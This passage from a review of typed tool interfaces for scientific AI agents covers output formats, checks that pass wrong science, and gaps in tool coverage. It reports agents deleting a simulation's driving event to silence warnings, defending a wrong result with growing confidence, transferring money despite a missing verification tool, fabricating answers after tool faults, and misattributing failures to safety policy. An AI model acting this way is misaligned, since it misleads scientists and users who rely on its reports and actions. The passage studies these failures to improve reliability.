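In the agent experiments, domain tools change both the model's output format and the work it has to do. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (Singh and Vempati, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the format. Each model wrote a single response, without tools or feedback. In one version of a request, the model wrote commands for programs such as MadGraph directly. In the other, it filled in named fields, such as the particles and the beam energy, from which ordinary software could write the commands.

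Singh and Vempati tested five requests on 42 deployments, each a model running on a particular service or computer. Passes rose from 21 of 210 with direct commands to 159 of 210 with typed fields. Among models with fewer than 50 billion parameters, passes rose from 2 of 125 to 81 of 125. Only one deployment had a lower average score with typed fields, mainly because it often failed to produce readable JSON.

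The errors were mostly in syntax. In MadGraph, the antiparticle of the top quark is "t~", but some models wrote "tbar". Of 306 failed responses to a slightly larger set of requests for direct commands, 302 contained an error of syntax, format or naming convention. Many also lacked information that the user had asked for, but only four failed on physics content alone.

The scoring favoured typed fields. Models often wrap their output in code-formatting markers, and the scoring program ignored these around typed fields but rejected direct commands that contained them. Singh and Vempati rescored the responses of 17 deployments, applying the same rule to both versions. Typed fields still passed more often, though the size of the advantage depended on the rule. When the markers were ignored, direct commands passed 11 of 85 times and typed fields 72 of 85. When the markers were rejected, the counts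 were 2 and 20.

The two versions also differed in their instructions, and this second difference is harder to remove. The typed version listed every field the model had to fill in, which also served as a checklist. Singh and Vempati did not give this list to models writing direct commands, so the gain may come partly from clearer instructions.

### Calling typed functions from code

A developer can also keep the typed operations and let the agent call them from its own code. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with ordinary JSON calls, using 14 models and 309 general tasks, such as finding the area of a triangle. In the code version, the model wrote a Python script that called functions with the same names and argument types as the JSON calls.

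Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the 14 models, but its average accuracy was slightly lower, at 77.0% against 78.6%. The lower average is due to three OpenAI models, which wrote the escape sequence for a line break where Python needed an actual line break, so any script longer than one line failed. Without these three models, the averages are 82.3% for code and 78.0% for JSON. As in the HEPTAPOD benchmark, the problem was passing a long script through a tool call.

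Code helps most when a task needs many calls. Using JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 made every required call when a task needed 70, but never made all of them when a task needed 100. With code, it could use a loop and made all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol also managed 100 calls in JSON, so this limit does not apply to every model. A loop could help a scientist scan hundreds of temperatures, and each call in it could still go through a typed operation that checks the value.

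Patel and colleagues did not test whether models use the results of function calls correctly, because their functions only returned the arguments they received. In one task, the model had to calculate a circle's circumference and use it as the side of a square. Its script called the circumference function, but then calculated 2πr separately and used that value for the square. The substitution is harmless for a circle, but an agent cannot replace the result of a long simulation with a known formula.

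Other comparisons of code with structured calls also differ in the size of the effect they found. Patel and colleagues cite CodeAct, a 2024 study in which code raised success by up to 20% on tasks with several tools. They also cite a 2026 study of programming tasks in which restricting agents to code changed pass rates by less than three percentage points.

### Whether a required format harms reasoning

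A schema could also make a model reason less well, since the model has to solve the problem and follow the format at once. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports that requiring structured output lowered accuracy for most combinations of open-weight model, task and format. Recent closed models showed almost no loss. Most of the loss came from the instruction to use the format and occurred with or without constrained decoding. Letting the model reason freely before formatting its answer recovered most of the lost accuracy.

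*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) attributes the loss to a lack of spare capacity in the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without a required format, but the smaller Claude Haiku's score fell by 36 percentage points when a format was required. In an analysis of 81 failures, weaker models tended to leave out reasoning steps, while stronger ones made arithmetic errors. In both papers, the loss is small for strong models, so it mainly matters to researchers who run small models on their own computers.

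*Natural Language Tools* (2025) reports a larger effect. Replacing JSON calls with plain language raised tool-use accuracy from 69.1% to 87.5%. The model listed every available tool and wrote "yes" or "no" beside each. This can help it choose a tool, but a scientific call also needs values such as a temperature or a file path.

These losses and the large gain from typed fields in HEPToolBench were measured against different baselines, so they need not conflict. The studies of reasoning compare a required format with free prose. A simulation program cannot read prose, so HEPToolBench compared JSON with MadGraph's own syntax, which is just as strict and probably much rarer in training data. An agent can also reason in prose before it writes a call, which is the remedy *The Format Tax* recommends.

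### Typing, packaged expertise and shorter output

The way runs failed without domain tools suggests why the tools helped. In the decay-formula task, Haiku 4.5 produced an answer that the software could grade in all 80 runs without domain tools, but the physics was usually wrong. Format was therefore not the main obstacle, and most of the gain probably came from the expertise built into the tools, which did the algebra with fixed conventions. In the leptoquark search, by contrast, shorter output clearly mattered, because long scripts caused most of the malformed calls.

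Shorter output helps in ordinary programming too. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) let agents edit a program by naming the part to change and writing only its new content. Most models wrote less text, and requests to the model fell by up to 20%.

The best evidence on typing itself comes from *HEPLocalAgent 1.0* (2026), which describes a system that Singh and Vempati built alongside their benchmark. A language model proposes a simulation in typed fields. Ordinary software then looks for values stated explicitly in the user's request, such as the collision energy, and restores any that the model has changed. It also checks the result before writing the commands. In a test with four models, commands written directly by the models passed 2 of 61 times, and typed fields alone passed 8 of 61. Adding the restored values and checks raised this to 52 of 61. Typing alone contributed little, but the later steps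 depended on it, because software can correct a beam energy far more easily in a named field than in free text.

With this design, the program may change a request that does not fit the fields. Singh and Vempati wrote 96 deliberately problematic requests, and for 57 of them the program dropped, reinterpreted or filled in part of the request by default, then reached the step where the user approves the simulation. A user who approved without reading carefully would have run a different simulation from the one requested.

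Two further experiments would better separate the causes. In the first, the agent would get the same scientific functions as an ordinary Python library, with the same documentation but no type checks. If it did equally well, the expertise built into the functions would explain the gain. In the second, the agent would lose its general Python tool and have only the typed operations, which would directly measure how much the restriction reduces its performance.

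The decay-formula task gives a rough idea of how much restricting an agent to domain tools can lower its pass rate. Menzo and colleagues left two problems out of the comparison because the domain tools could not express the interactions involved. An agent limited to those tools would have failed both, and counting ten failed runs for each would lower Haiku 4.5's pass rate with domain tools from 79% to 63%.

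## Valid calls that still give wrong science

An agent can fail even when the operation it needs exists and accepts the call. This differs from a coverage gap, where the interface cannot express the physics. In the decay-formula task, for example, Haiku 4.5 failed 17 of 80 runs on problems that its domain tools could express.

Bai and colleagues distinguish three levels of validity, which help to locate such failures. One exercise in their quantum chemistry benchmark is to calculate the ring strain of cycloalkanes, the extra energy that a ring of carbon atoms stores, largely because its bonds are bent. Cycloalkanes have only single bonds, but in the harder version of the exercise, GPT-4.1 often built cycloalkenes, which have a double bond in the ring. With six carbon atoms, for example, this gives cyclohexene (C₆H₁₀) instead of cyclohexane (C₆H₁₂).

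| Level | Requirement | Cyclohexene instead of cyclohexane |
|---|---|---|
| Structural validity | The data have the declared form | Passes |
| Procedural verifiability | Someone can check the steps against a written protocol | Passes |
| Scientific validity | The evidence answers the research question | Fails |

A schema ensures only the first level. The data type for a molecule accepts both compounds, because each has an even number of electrons and can be a neutral singlet. The software can then find cyclohexene's stable shape, confirm it from the vibrations and record every step correctly, but the energies are for the wrong molecule.

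The request gave the general formula of a cycloalkane, CₙH₂ₙ, so a test that counted atoms would have rejected cyclohexene. It would still have accepted hexene, an open chain with the same formula as cyclohexane, unless it also checked for a ring. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did not make this error with the same tools, so the improvement came from the model, not the interface.

### An approximation outside its domain of validity

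Suppose an agent asks the typed density function for the density of carbon dioxide at 100 bar (10⁷ pascals) and 320 kelvin. These are roughly the conditions a kilometre underground, where companies inject carbon dioxide for storage. With a molar mass of 0.04401 kilograms per mole, the ideal gas law gives

ρ = pM/(RT) = (10⁷ × 0.04401)/(8.314 × 320) ≈ 165 kg/m³

Both inputs have the right type, the temperature is above absolute zero, and the result is in units of density. But the function's answer is 63% too low. The correct density is 448 kg/m³, according to the reference tables in *A New Equation of State for Carbon Dioxide* (Span and Wagner, 1996), hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). At this pressure the molecules are close enough to attract one another strongly, which the ideal gas law ignores. An engineer who relied on the function would conclude that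 an underground space can hold little more than a third of the carbon dioxide it actually can.

Harvey and Lemmon (2022), in *New Reference Equation of State for Carbon Dioxide*, describe a replacement that NIST developed to correct some deficiencies in the 1996 reference equation, including spurious behaviour near the critical point, where liquid and gas become indistinguishable. They still consider the 1996 equation accurate at most conditions of industrial interest, so its deficiencies cannot explain a gap of 63%.

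The ideal gas law's error depends on temperature as well as pressure, so a maximum pressure in the schema is an incomplete safeguard. The table compares the law with Span and Wagner's values at 100 bar.

| Temperature (K) | Reference density (kg/m³) | Ideal gas law (kg/m³) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 448.3 | 165.4 | −63% |
| 400 | 161.5 | 132.3 | −18% |
| 500 | 113.1 | 105.9 | −6% |
| 700 | 75.5 | 75.6 | +0.2% |
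| 1,000 | 51.8 | 52.9 | +2% |

A limit of 50 bar would block the bad calculation at 320 kelvin, but also the good one at 700 kelvin. A better check tests pressure and temperature together. For a real gas,

pM/(ρRT) = 1 + Bp/(RT) + …

where B is a measured quantity that depends on the gas and the temperature. The ideal gas law keeps only the 1, so it is a fair approximation when the next term is small. For carbon dioxide at 100 bar, that term is about −0.4 at 320 kelvin and +0.02 at 1,000 kelvin. A rule that refuses any call where its size exceeds 0.05 would accept the last two rows of the table and refuse the others.

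The check does not require the correct answer. Including the extra term at 320 kelvin would raise the density only to about 275 kg/m³, far below the correct 448, but the term is large enough to show that the approximation has failed. The developer has to supply B for every gas and decide how much error users can tolerate.

Simulations of moving atoms have a similar weakness. Park and colleagues point out that even if the AI components work perfectly, a simulation can fail because of the limits of its force field, the formula that approximates the forces between atoms.

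### A correct calculation on the wrong material

In Bai and colleagues' study of porous crystals, two agents each wrote a workflow to compare measured surface areas with calculated ones. The agents were El Agente Gráfico, using GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Code, which began with Claude Fable 5 but made most of its requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Both had five articles for development and three more for testing.

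Each article gives a database number for the crystal structure of its material. In both workflows, a language model extracts this number and the measured surface area from the article. Ordinary software then opens the matching database file, tries to remove solvent molecules from the structure, and calculates how much of its surface a small spherical probe can reach.

During development, the file for the material UNSW-100 contained bromine, which belongs in UNSW-101, and the file for UNSW-101 had no bromine. Gráfico's identity check compares the chemical elements, name and crystal symmetry in each file with those in the article. Claude Code wrote 23 tests and its workflow passed them all, but none of them made this comparison.

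The test articles contained a similar swap. One describes Zr-abtc, a zirconium material that contains nitrogen, but the file with its number had no nitrogen and matched another material in the same article. Gráfico's check blocked the calculation. Claude Code's workflow used the file and calculated a surface area of 2,907 square metres per gram for Zr-abtc, while the measured value was 1,318. After the user allowed Gráfico to use the correct file, it calculated 1,192.

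A large gap between calculated and measured values does not reliably indicate a swapped file, because the two can differ even for the right material. For three development materials that passed the identity check, Gráfico calculated an accessible area of zero, although the articles reported values between 317 and 796. The calculation treats the crystal as rigid and computes a different quantity from the one measured in the experiment. For UNSW-101, the article gave no measured value to compare with.

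An audit of the steps might not have found the error either, because it was reasonable for Claude Code's workflow to open the file whose number appeared in the article. The mistake was to assume that the file with that number had the right contents, and only comparing the file with the chemistry in the article could expose it.

One drawback of the identity check was that it also blocked a third zirconium material, whose file lacked a usable chemical formula, until Gráfico changed the check to read the elements from the list of atoms. Since each agent wrote only one workflow, the study shows that the check is useful but not which agent is generally more careful.

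### Valid parts in the wrong combination

A simulation's input file can be wrong even when each setting is acceptable on its own. *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) gives the example of a plausible permeability, a measure of how easily fluid flows through rock, assigned to the wrong region. A range check accepts the value, and only comparing the file with the request can reveal the error.

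One study tested an agent system in 80 attempts at two carbon dioxide storage problems. Giving the language model current documentation and working examples raised the number of structurally valid inputs from 5 of 20 to 20 of 20. But all 20 simulations passed the full set of checks, including those after the run, only when ordinary code also prepared the complete physical set-up. For instance, this code calculates the starting underground pressure from the density in the chosen fluid model, so that the two are consistent.

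In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often valid parts combine to describe the wrong problem. They used MOOSE, a program that solves equations for processes such as heat flow and deformation. A MOOSE input file lists objects, most of which add one term to the equations or set a condition at a boundary. If the file omits a boundary condition, MOOSE normally applies a default of no flow through that boundary. If a user asks for a plate that loses heat through one side and the file omits that condition, MOOSE could therefore simulate an insulated plate without showing an error message.

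Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash each wrote inputs for 220 requests. Depending on the model, 41% to 60% of the inputs that ran described a different problem from the expert's reference. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, the share was 68%. On a smaller set of requests, 56 of 63 mismatched inputs gave solutions that differed from the reference by more than 1%, compared with 6 of 48 matching inputs. The models had only one attempt, and the OpenAI models ran with reasoning turned off, so these figures probably overstate the error rate of an agent that can reason and revise.

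#### When two correct operations disagree

A composition error occurs when each operation is correct but they rest on different assumptions. In their survey of particle-physics agents, Menzo and colleagues warn that an agent combining software from several groups may not notice assumptions that the documentation leaves out. Such errors can involve conventions, the order of an approximation or the reference frame:

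- **Conventions.** Simulation programs give each collision a weight, from which other programs calculate a cross-section. In some files the weights add up to the cross-section, while in others their average equals it. If a sample has 10,000 equally weighted events and a cross-section of 0.10 picobarns, each weight is 0.00001 under the first convention and 0.10 under the second. A program that averages weights meant for adding gets a result 10,000 times too small.
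- **Approximation order.** Theorists often calculate a decay rate as a leading term plus corrections. Suppose the corrections raise all of a particle's decay rates by 20%, and one decay makes up half the total. If an agent divides the corrected rate for that decay by the uncorrected total, it gets 60% instead of 50%.
- **Reference frame.** A Higgs boson at rest can decay into two photons of 62.5 GeV each. If the boson moves through the detector at 60% of the speed of light, a photon emitted straight ahead has 125 GeV as seen by the detector. A tool that selects photons above 100 GeV keeps this photon if it receives the detector energy, but discards it if it receives the energy in the boson's own frame.

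The units are consistent in all three cases, and every value has the declared type. Testing each operation separately would not find the problem either, because each gives correct results under its own assumptions.

### Scientific contracts

Menzo and colleagues propose a remedy they call a machine-readable scientific contract. A schema might state that an input is a number, and a contract would add that it is a mass in GeV, measured in the laboratory frame and calculated to a stated order. Each operation's contract would list the scientific properties it requires of its inputs and guarantees for its outputs, in a shared vocabulary with numbered versions.

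A compatibility resolver would compare these contracts when a researcher selects a set of tools, and again whenever one operation passes a result to another. Some properties depend on the arguments in a call, such as the order of approximation the agent requests for a calculation. The system would attach these properties to the result for the resolver to check later. The language model would only have to read any mismatches, possible conversions and unresolved assumptions, instead of the full contracts.

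The resolver would return one of four verdicts. The examples below apply them to the errors above.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible | The output has the properties that the next operation requires | Both operations use energies in the detector's frame |
| Convertible | A registered program can convert the output | The energies are in the boson's frame, but its velocity and the photons' directions are known |
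| Incompatible | The properties conflict and no conversion is available | The next operation requires a corrected rate, but the output contains only the leading term |
| Unresolved | The contracts do not contain enough information | The file does not state how its weights are normalised |

According to Menzo and colleagues, no shared system of this kind existed for agents in particle physics in September 2026. They note that earlier efforts in the field showed that similar information is hard to maintain across different analysis systems. Since existing software rarely comes with such contracts, the first resolvers would probably often return "unresolved".

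*Beyond a Better Score* (2026) describes a system for building machine-learning models of physics data. Typed contracts define what each stage must receive and produce, so a scientist can take over a stage from an agent. The paper cautions that meeting a contract "does not establish scientific correctness".

Song and colleagues tested a related idea on MOOSE with a checker that reads the equations and conditions from an input file, without running it, and compares them with a reference description of the intended problem. The checker marks each item as satisfied, violated or unresolved. It flagged 1,286 of 1,313 changes to expert inputs that altered the physics. It accepted none of the other 27, because it never passes an item it cannot interpret. It also accepted all 962 rewritten inputs that left the physics unchanged. This is good evidence that software can compare scientific assumptions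 reliably when it has a correct reference and the program's equations are explicit.

Contracts help less when the description itself is wrong. If a contract identified each crystal only by its database number, the swapped files would still pass. To catch the ideal-gas error, a contract would need a rule for the domain of validity, such as the limit on Bp/(RT), and the resolver could apply that rule only once it had the pressure and temperature.

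### False confidence from a passed check

A passed check can mislead if someone treats it as evidence about something it did not test. Claude Code's 23 successful tests, for example, did not check whether the crystal files held the right materials.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Song and colleagues gave models a report from their checker and one chance to repair an input. In normal use no expert reference exists, so the checker compared the input with the model's own written interpretation of the request. When that interpretation was wrong, models sometimes changed correct code to match it, which moved the input further from what the user wanted. For all three models tested this way, the report was at first less helpful than asking the model to review its own work, but became more helpful as Song and colleagues corrected the interpretation step by step.

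An agent can also satisfy a check by removing whatever triggered the warning. While developing their system, Taverniers and colleagues found that rewriting an input file to eliminate warnings had also removed the event that drove the simulation. The program then exited without calculating a single time step. Their system now favours small edits and checks that each repair preserves the required parts of the input. *Structure Before Intelligence* (2026) addresses a similar risk by setting the scientific target, units and tolerances before a run, and forbidding any model to change the target or a tolerance to make a result pass.

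Asking an agent to check its own physics can make it more confident in a mistake. *False Summit and Silent Drift* describes a case in which Claude modelled a gas depositing material on a surface but left out the factor that slows deposition as the surface fills up. When the researchers questioned the odd result, Claude defended it with an argument about reaction speeds. Under further prompting, Claude gave more elaborate versions of the same wrong argument and grew more confident, without correcting the equations. This is a single case and did not involve a typed check, but it suggests that an agent's confident explanation is a poor substitute for an independent test.

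None of these studies measured whether scientists inspect a result less carefully after it has passed an automatic check. Reporting what each check covered is a sensible precaution. Taverniers and colleagues keep separate results for the input's structure, its physical consistency and its agreement with the request. Their system also logs each default value its ordinary code supplies, with the reason. The log omits values the language model supplied, so a reader cannot tell whether the model took each one from the user or made it up.

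## When the needed physics is missing from the interface

Better checks cannot help an agent that needs an operation the interface lacks. The consequences of this coverage gap depend on how the software and the agent react, and are not always visible to the user.

| Outcome | Example | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Visible refusal | The software rejects a calculation that it does not support | An error message or an explanation |
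| Silent substitution | The agent uses a similar operation that is available | A normal-looking answer to a different problem |
| Forced wrong law | The units of the available quantities allow only one formula, which is wrong | A formula with consistent units |
| Rejected observation | A range limit excludes a correct measurement | A warning or a hole in the data |
| Question never asked | Nobody attempts a problem that the tools do not serve | Nothing |

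A refusal at least shows the user that something is missing, but it can end work that could have continued. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) describes an agent that had to check a published claim about how an extra bromine atom moves through a crystal. The supplied files described a different process, the movement of a vacant bromine site. The agent noticed the mismatch and declared the task impossible, partly because new inputs would take too much computing time. It did not try a fallback. The agent could write its own code, so it lacked data rather than an operation. Stopping was still better than running the supplied files, which would have given a believable result for the wrong process.

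### A Higgs decay that the tools cannot calculate

About one Higgs boson in 440 decays into two photons, and physicists discovered the particle in 2012 partly through this decay. Photons interact directly only with electrically charged particles, and the Higgs boson has no charge. The decay therefore goes through a loop of short-lived charged particles, mainly W bosons and top quarks. Diagrammatica, the particle-theory toolkit described earlier, does exact calculations only for tree-level diagrams, which have no loops. An agent can specify a decay into two particles, with at most one internal line, or a collision in which two particles become two others, but it cannot specify a loop.

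The request would not necessarily fail, however. One of the toolkit's 20 vertex types connects a spinless particle directly to two photons, which physicists use as shorthand for a loop when they do not need its details. An agent could enter one Higgs boson, two photons and this vertex, and every field would be valid. The toolkit's formula for massless products then gives

Γ = g²m³/(8π)

where m is the mass of the Higgs boson and g is the strength of the vertex. (The summary table of the same calculations has m⁵ instead of m³. A unit check would catch this, because in particle physicists' usual units g is one over an energy and Γ is an energy.)

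This formula needs a value for g, which contains all the physics of the loop, including a partial cancellation between the W boson and top quark contributions. If the agent calculated g from the measured decay rate, the formula would only return that measurement. Menzo and colleagues did not test this case, so it is unclear whether an agent would notice that it had not answered the question.

Diagrammatica's rough estimates do allow loops. A triangular loop has three vertices with three lines each and three external lines, so the toolkit's counting rule correctly gives (9 − 3)/2 = 3 internal lines. But the estimate would probably be much too large. The toolkit multiplies the squared amplitude by 1/(16π²) for each loop. This is reasonable when a loop slightly corrects a tree-level process, because the main correction is the product of the tree-level and loop amplitudes. The Higgs decay has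 no tree-level amplitude, so the loop amplitude is itself squared, and the factor should appear twice. Leaving out the second factor makes the estimate about 158 times too large, other things being equal. When Menzo and colleagues compared two rough estimates of rare muon decays with full calculations, one was about half the correct value and the other about four times too large.

Another gap could make a total wrong even when each calculation in it is correct. Each exact calculation covers one diagram, and the agent adds the results of separate calls when it needs a total. Adding works for a Z boson that decays into electrons or muons, because these outcomes do not interfere. But in some theories a particle can decay into the same products through two couplings, and the amplitudes must then be added before squaring. If the two amplitudes are equal, the correct width is (1 + 1)² = 4 times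 the width from one coupling, whereas adding two separate results gives 1² + 1² = 2 times. Menzo and colleagues acknowledge that the toolkit cannot derive the missing interference term from a single coupling.

#### "The tools define the ceiling"

Menzo and colleagues accept such limits in exchange for reliability. "The tools define the ceiling", they write, because the agent's abilities depend on what the designer foresaw. In their view, an agent can calculate any decay that the tools support, but cannot notice an unexpected identity between two results or propose a new way to parametrise a problem. They describe an alternative in which the agent does its own algebra and receives the relevant theory when it needs it. The agent is then limited by the model's reasoning ability instead of the tools, but it can again make mistakes with conventions. They recommend tools for mechanical steps, such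 as summing over spins, and free reasoning for strategic ones, such as choosing which process to study.

Their own test suggests that this limit is less strict. After calculating its catalogue of decay formulas, the agent compared them and pointed out that the ratio of two widths could distinguish a scalar coupling from a pseudoscalar one. This was not a new result, but it shows that an agent can find relations between results that no tool was designed to find. The agent also had a command line, so it could have written a loop calculation itself, but without the fixed conventions that are the main reason to use Diagrammatica. Menzo and colleagues plan to add one-loop calculations.

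### What language models do when a tool is missing

Whether an agent refuses or substitutes depends partly on the model. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of everyday tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. In one group of pairs, the agent had all the tools it needed for the first version of the task but not for the second. A model passed a pair only if it did the first version and either declined the second or asked for clarification on it.

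The average pass rate for this group was 67%, the highest of eight kinds of problem, compared with 28% when the agent had to notice conflicting evidence. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Passed both versions | Declined the second version, if it did the first correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.7% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 100% |
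| GPT-5.5 | 75.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40.5% | 46.4% |
| GPT-4o | 38.0% | 47.5% |

Three models therefore never missed the gap in tasks they could otherwise do, although each group had fewer than 40 pairs and each model tried each task once. All six models now have successors. In one serious failure, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a verification tool was missing, then transferred $500 anyway.

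Gaps in scientific interfaces are probably harder to notice. An agent asked to send an email without an email tool has nothing similar to use, whereas Diagrammatica has a vertex that seems to fit the Higgs decay. Under the scoring instructions in *UniACE* (2026), another evaluation of agents, an agent passes if it finds a valid workaround for a missing tool, and fails if it uses an unrelated tool, pretends the tool exists or does not mention the limitation. In science, it can take an expert to tell a valid workaround from the wrong tool.

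Experiments with broken tools suggest that a plausible result is more dangerous than a refusal. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) introduced faults into 2,100 runs by four agents. When a tool denied permission, the agents reported the failure or gave no result in 78.1% of runs, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 15.3%. When a tool returned incomplete data that looked normal, they stated such an answer as fact in 38.3% of runs. In one run, an agent received half of the rows and reported a total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. An operation that solves the wrong physics problem also returns a normal-looking result, so agents may accept it just as readily, although nobody has tested this directly.

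*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) found that the wording of a refusal also affects whether an agent stops, and cites another study in which an explicit error flag eliminated invented answers. For a scientific interface, "this toolkit does not support loops" is probably a better message than "invalid diagram", which may lead the agent to keep changing the diagram until the toolkit accepts it.

An agent can also stop for a good reason but misreport it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) has a separate category for answers that blame a tool failure on a policy or safety restriction. A scientist who reads such an answer would have no reason to ask the developer for the missing operation.

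### How units can force a wrong law

A search for equations can have a coverage gap in its list of quantities. Suppose that a program with strict unit rules has to find the energy of black-body radiation, the light inside a hot, closed oven. It looks for u, the energy per unit of volume and frequency. It may use the frequency ν, the thermal energy kT (Boltzmann's constant times the temperature) and the speed of light c. In the order (mass, length, time), their dimensions are:

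- u: (1, −1, −1)
- ν: (0, 0, −1)
- kT: (1, 2, −2)
- c: (0, 1, −1)

Let u = C·νᵃ(kT)ᵇcᵈ, where C is a pure number. The exponents on both sides must match:

- mass: b = 1
- length: 2b + d = −1, so d = −3
- time: −a − 2b − d = −1, so a = 2

The result is

u = Cν²kT/c³

No other formula is possible, because the three quantities cannot form the pure number that the program would need for an exponential or any other function that could change the formula's shape. With C = 8π, this is the Rayleigh–Jeans formula of classical physics. It is accurate at low frequencies, but the energy it gives grows without limit as the frequency rises.

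In 1900, Max Planck introduced a new constant h, with units of energy multiplied by time. The combination x = hν/kT is then a pure number, and the units allow

u = (ν²kT/c³)·f(x)

for any function f. Units cannot determine f, but measurements agree with Planck's formula, in which f(x) = 8πx/(eˣ − 1). The ratio of the true energy to the Rayleigh–Jeans value is therefore x/(eˣ − 1).

| x = hν/kT | True energy divided by the Rayleigh–Jeans value | C needed to fit this point |
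|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 23.9 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 14.6 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.85 |

For green light at the temperature of the Sun's surface, x is about 5, so the forced formula gives roughly 30 times too much energy. More data would not help, because the program can adjust only C. The unit rule is always true, but here it excluded the right answer because one quantity was missing from the list.

The same gap would be obvious if the program used only kT and c to look for the total energy per unit volume across all frequencies, which has dimensions (1, −1, −2). Matching mass and length again gives b = 1 and d = −3, but the exponent of time is then +1 instead of −2. No formula works, so the program returns nothing and the user learns that a quantity is missing. With h included, the units give (kT)⁴/(h³c³), which is correctly proportional to the fourth power of the temperature.

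#### Constants with unknown units

Some search programs can add a constant whose units the user has not specified. Miles Cranmer's widely used program PySR lets a fitted constant take whatever units balance the formula, unless the user restricts constants to pure numbers. PySR could therefore in principle find Planck's formula without h on its list. If it tried an exponential of bν/kT, with b as an unknown constant, b would need units of energy multiplied by time to make the exponent a pure number. In PhySO, by contrast, the user sets the units of each adjustable constant before the search, so a user who did not suspect that a constant like h existed would have no reason to include one.

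However, free units weaken the check. In the earlier example of the falling object, a search program could accept the faulty formula mgh + ½mv by treating the ½ as a constant in metres per second. Any constant with free units can hide such an error.

### The ozone readings that software flagged

Range limits can exclude correct measurements. The best-known example is the Antarctic ozone hole, although the popular version of the story is wrong. According to the Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a school text, NASA scientists programmed their computer to ignore satellite readings outside the expected range. They found the low readings only by going back through the full record, after the British scientist Joe Farman had found the same values.

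The NASA scientists involved give a different account. Pukelsheim (1990), in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, printed a letter from Richard McPeters, who headed NASA's ozone processing team. McPeters wrote that the software never threw data away. It flagged values below 180 Dobson units as possible errors, because nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983. (One Dobson unit corresponds to a layer of pure ozone 0.01 millimetres thick.)

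Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, explain that the limit came from the method of calculation. The software estimated ozone using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height, which covered totals from 200 to 650 units. It could not reliably process readings far outside this range. The flag therefore marked the limit of the method's valid range and did not mean that lower values were considered impossible.

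The two accounts give this sequence of events:

- **October 1983:** The satellite measured very low ozone over Antarctica, but NASA's processing was running about nine months late.
- **June or July 1984:** The team processed the data and noticed a sudden increase in flags. It ruled out an instrument fault and compared the readings with those of a ground station at the South Pole, which reported about 300 units. The station was wrong, because its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths.
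- **October 1984:** New data from the South Pole confirmed the satellite's low readings.
- **December 1984:** The team submitted a summary of its results to a conference.
- **May 1985:** Farman and his colleagues published their measurements in *Nature*.
- **August 1985:** NASA scientists showed the first satellite map of the ozone hole at the conference in Prague.

McPeters traced the myth to a wrong answer given on the television programme *NOVA* by a colleague who had not been directly involved. *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (Gavin Schmidt, 2017) attributes the delay mainly to poor communication between research groups. For example, Farman's co-author Jonathan Shanklin had written to NASA about low readings in October 1983, but the letter went to a centre that did not manage the satellite instruments.

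Farman remembered NASA's work less favourably. In an interview that a reader quoted below Schmidt's article, he said the software had flagged about 70% of the data for one October and that nobody was looking. But he also said NASA knew of the low values months before his paper appeared. McPeters and Bhartia were defending their own work, but the conference summary supports their claim that they had found the low values before May 1985.

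The flag did little lasting harm because the software kept the original measurements and the team watched the number of flags. The team could then extend the set of profiles, at first by extrapolating from those for 200 and 250 units, and reprocess the data. If the software had refused low values and saved only the accepted ones, the popular version of the story would have been closer to the truth. Independent checks can also fail, as when faulty readings from the South Pole made a correct result look wrong.

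### Questions that nobody asks

A gap in the interface goes unnoticed if nobody attempts a problem that exposes it. In *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (2026), an agent logged its assumptions while building a simulation. It wrote a fluid density function that treated the fluid as compressible by default. This assumption was missing from the log because the agent had never considered compressibility as a choice. An alternative was available, so this was not a coverage gap, but a user who read the log would not have known to question the assumption.

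A long list of results can also make a missing calculation hard to notice. Menzo and colleagues asked their agent for every tree-level decay of one particle into two through a single vertex, for particles with spin 0, ½ or 1. Its catalogue uses the two vertices for photon-like particles only for decays of a spinless particle. One of these vertices also describes the decay of a spin-1 particle into a spinless particle and a photon, such as the decay of an omega meson into a neutral pion and a photon. The summary table, which Menzo and colleagues call complete, omits this type of decay. The vertex is on the toolkit's list, so the agent overlooked a calculation that it could at least have tried to specify. A decay whose vertex is not on the list would be even easier to miss.

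Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, argue that AI systems for physics still cannot pose the right questions or invent the right principles. They divide discoveries into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks, and give AI examples only of the first two. They count Planck's early formula as an equation that fitted the data without an underlying principle. By this account, a program that had Planck's constant, h, available could find the same formula but would not explain why h exists.

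#### Worlds with altered laws

Removing the restrictions does not guarantee that an agent will consider unfamiliar physics. In *MAD Physics*, Jain, Bennani and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini models on simulated worlds, some of which obey altered laws. With a limited measurement budget, the agent chooses what to measure, when and how precisely, and then predicts the system's state at a later time. It can write its own Python code, so the test measures the model's habits rather than the effect of a restricted interface.

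One set of worlds contains objects that attract one another inside a box. In some, gravity weakens with distance r as 1/r instead of 1/r², or has a ripple added to it. In others, an object becomes harder to accelerate in directions in which it has recently accelerated, and κ sets the strength of this effect. The table gives the average error in the predicted positions as a fraction of the box's diagonal. The second column for each model covers runs whose prompt also described a systematic strategy for choosing measurements.

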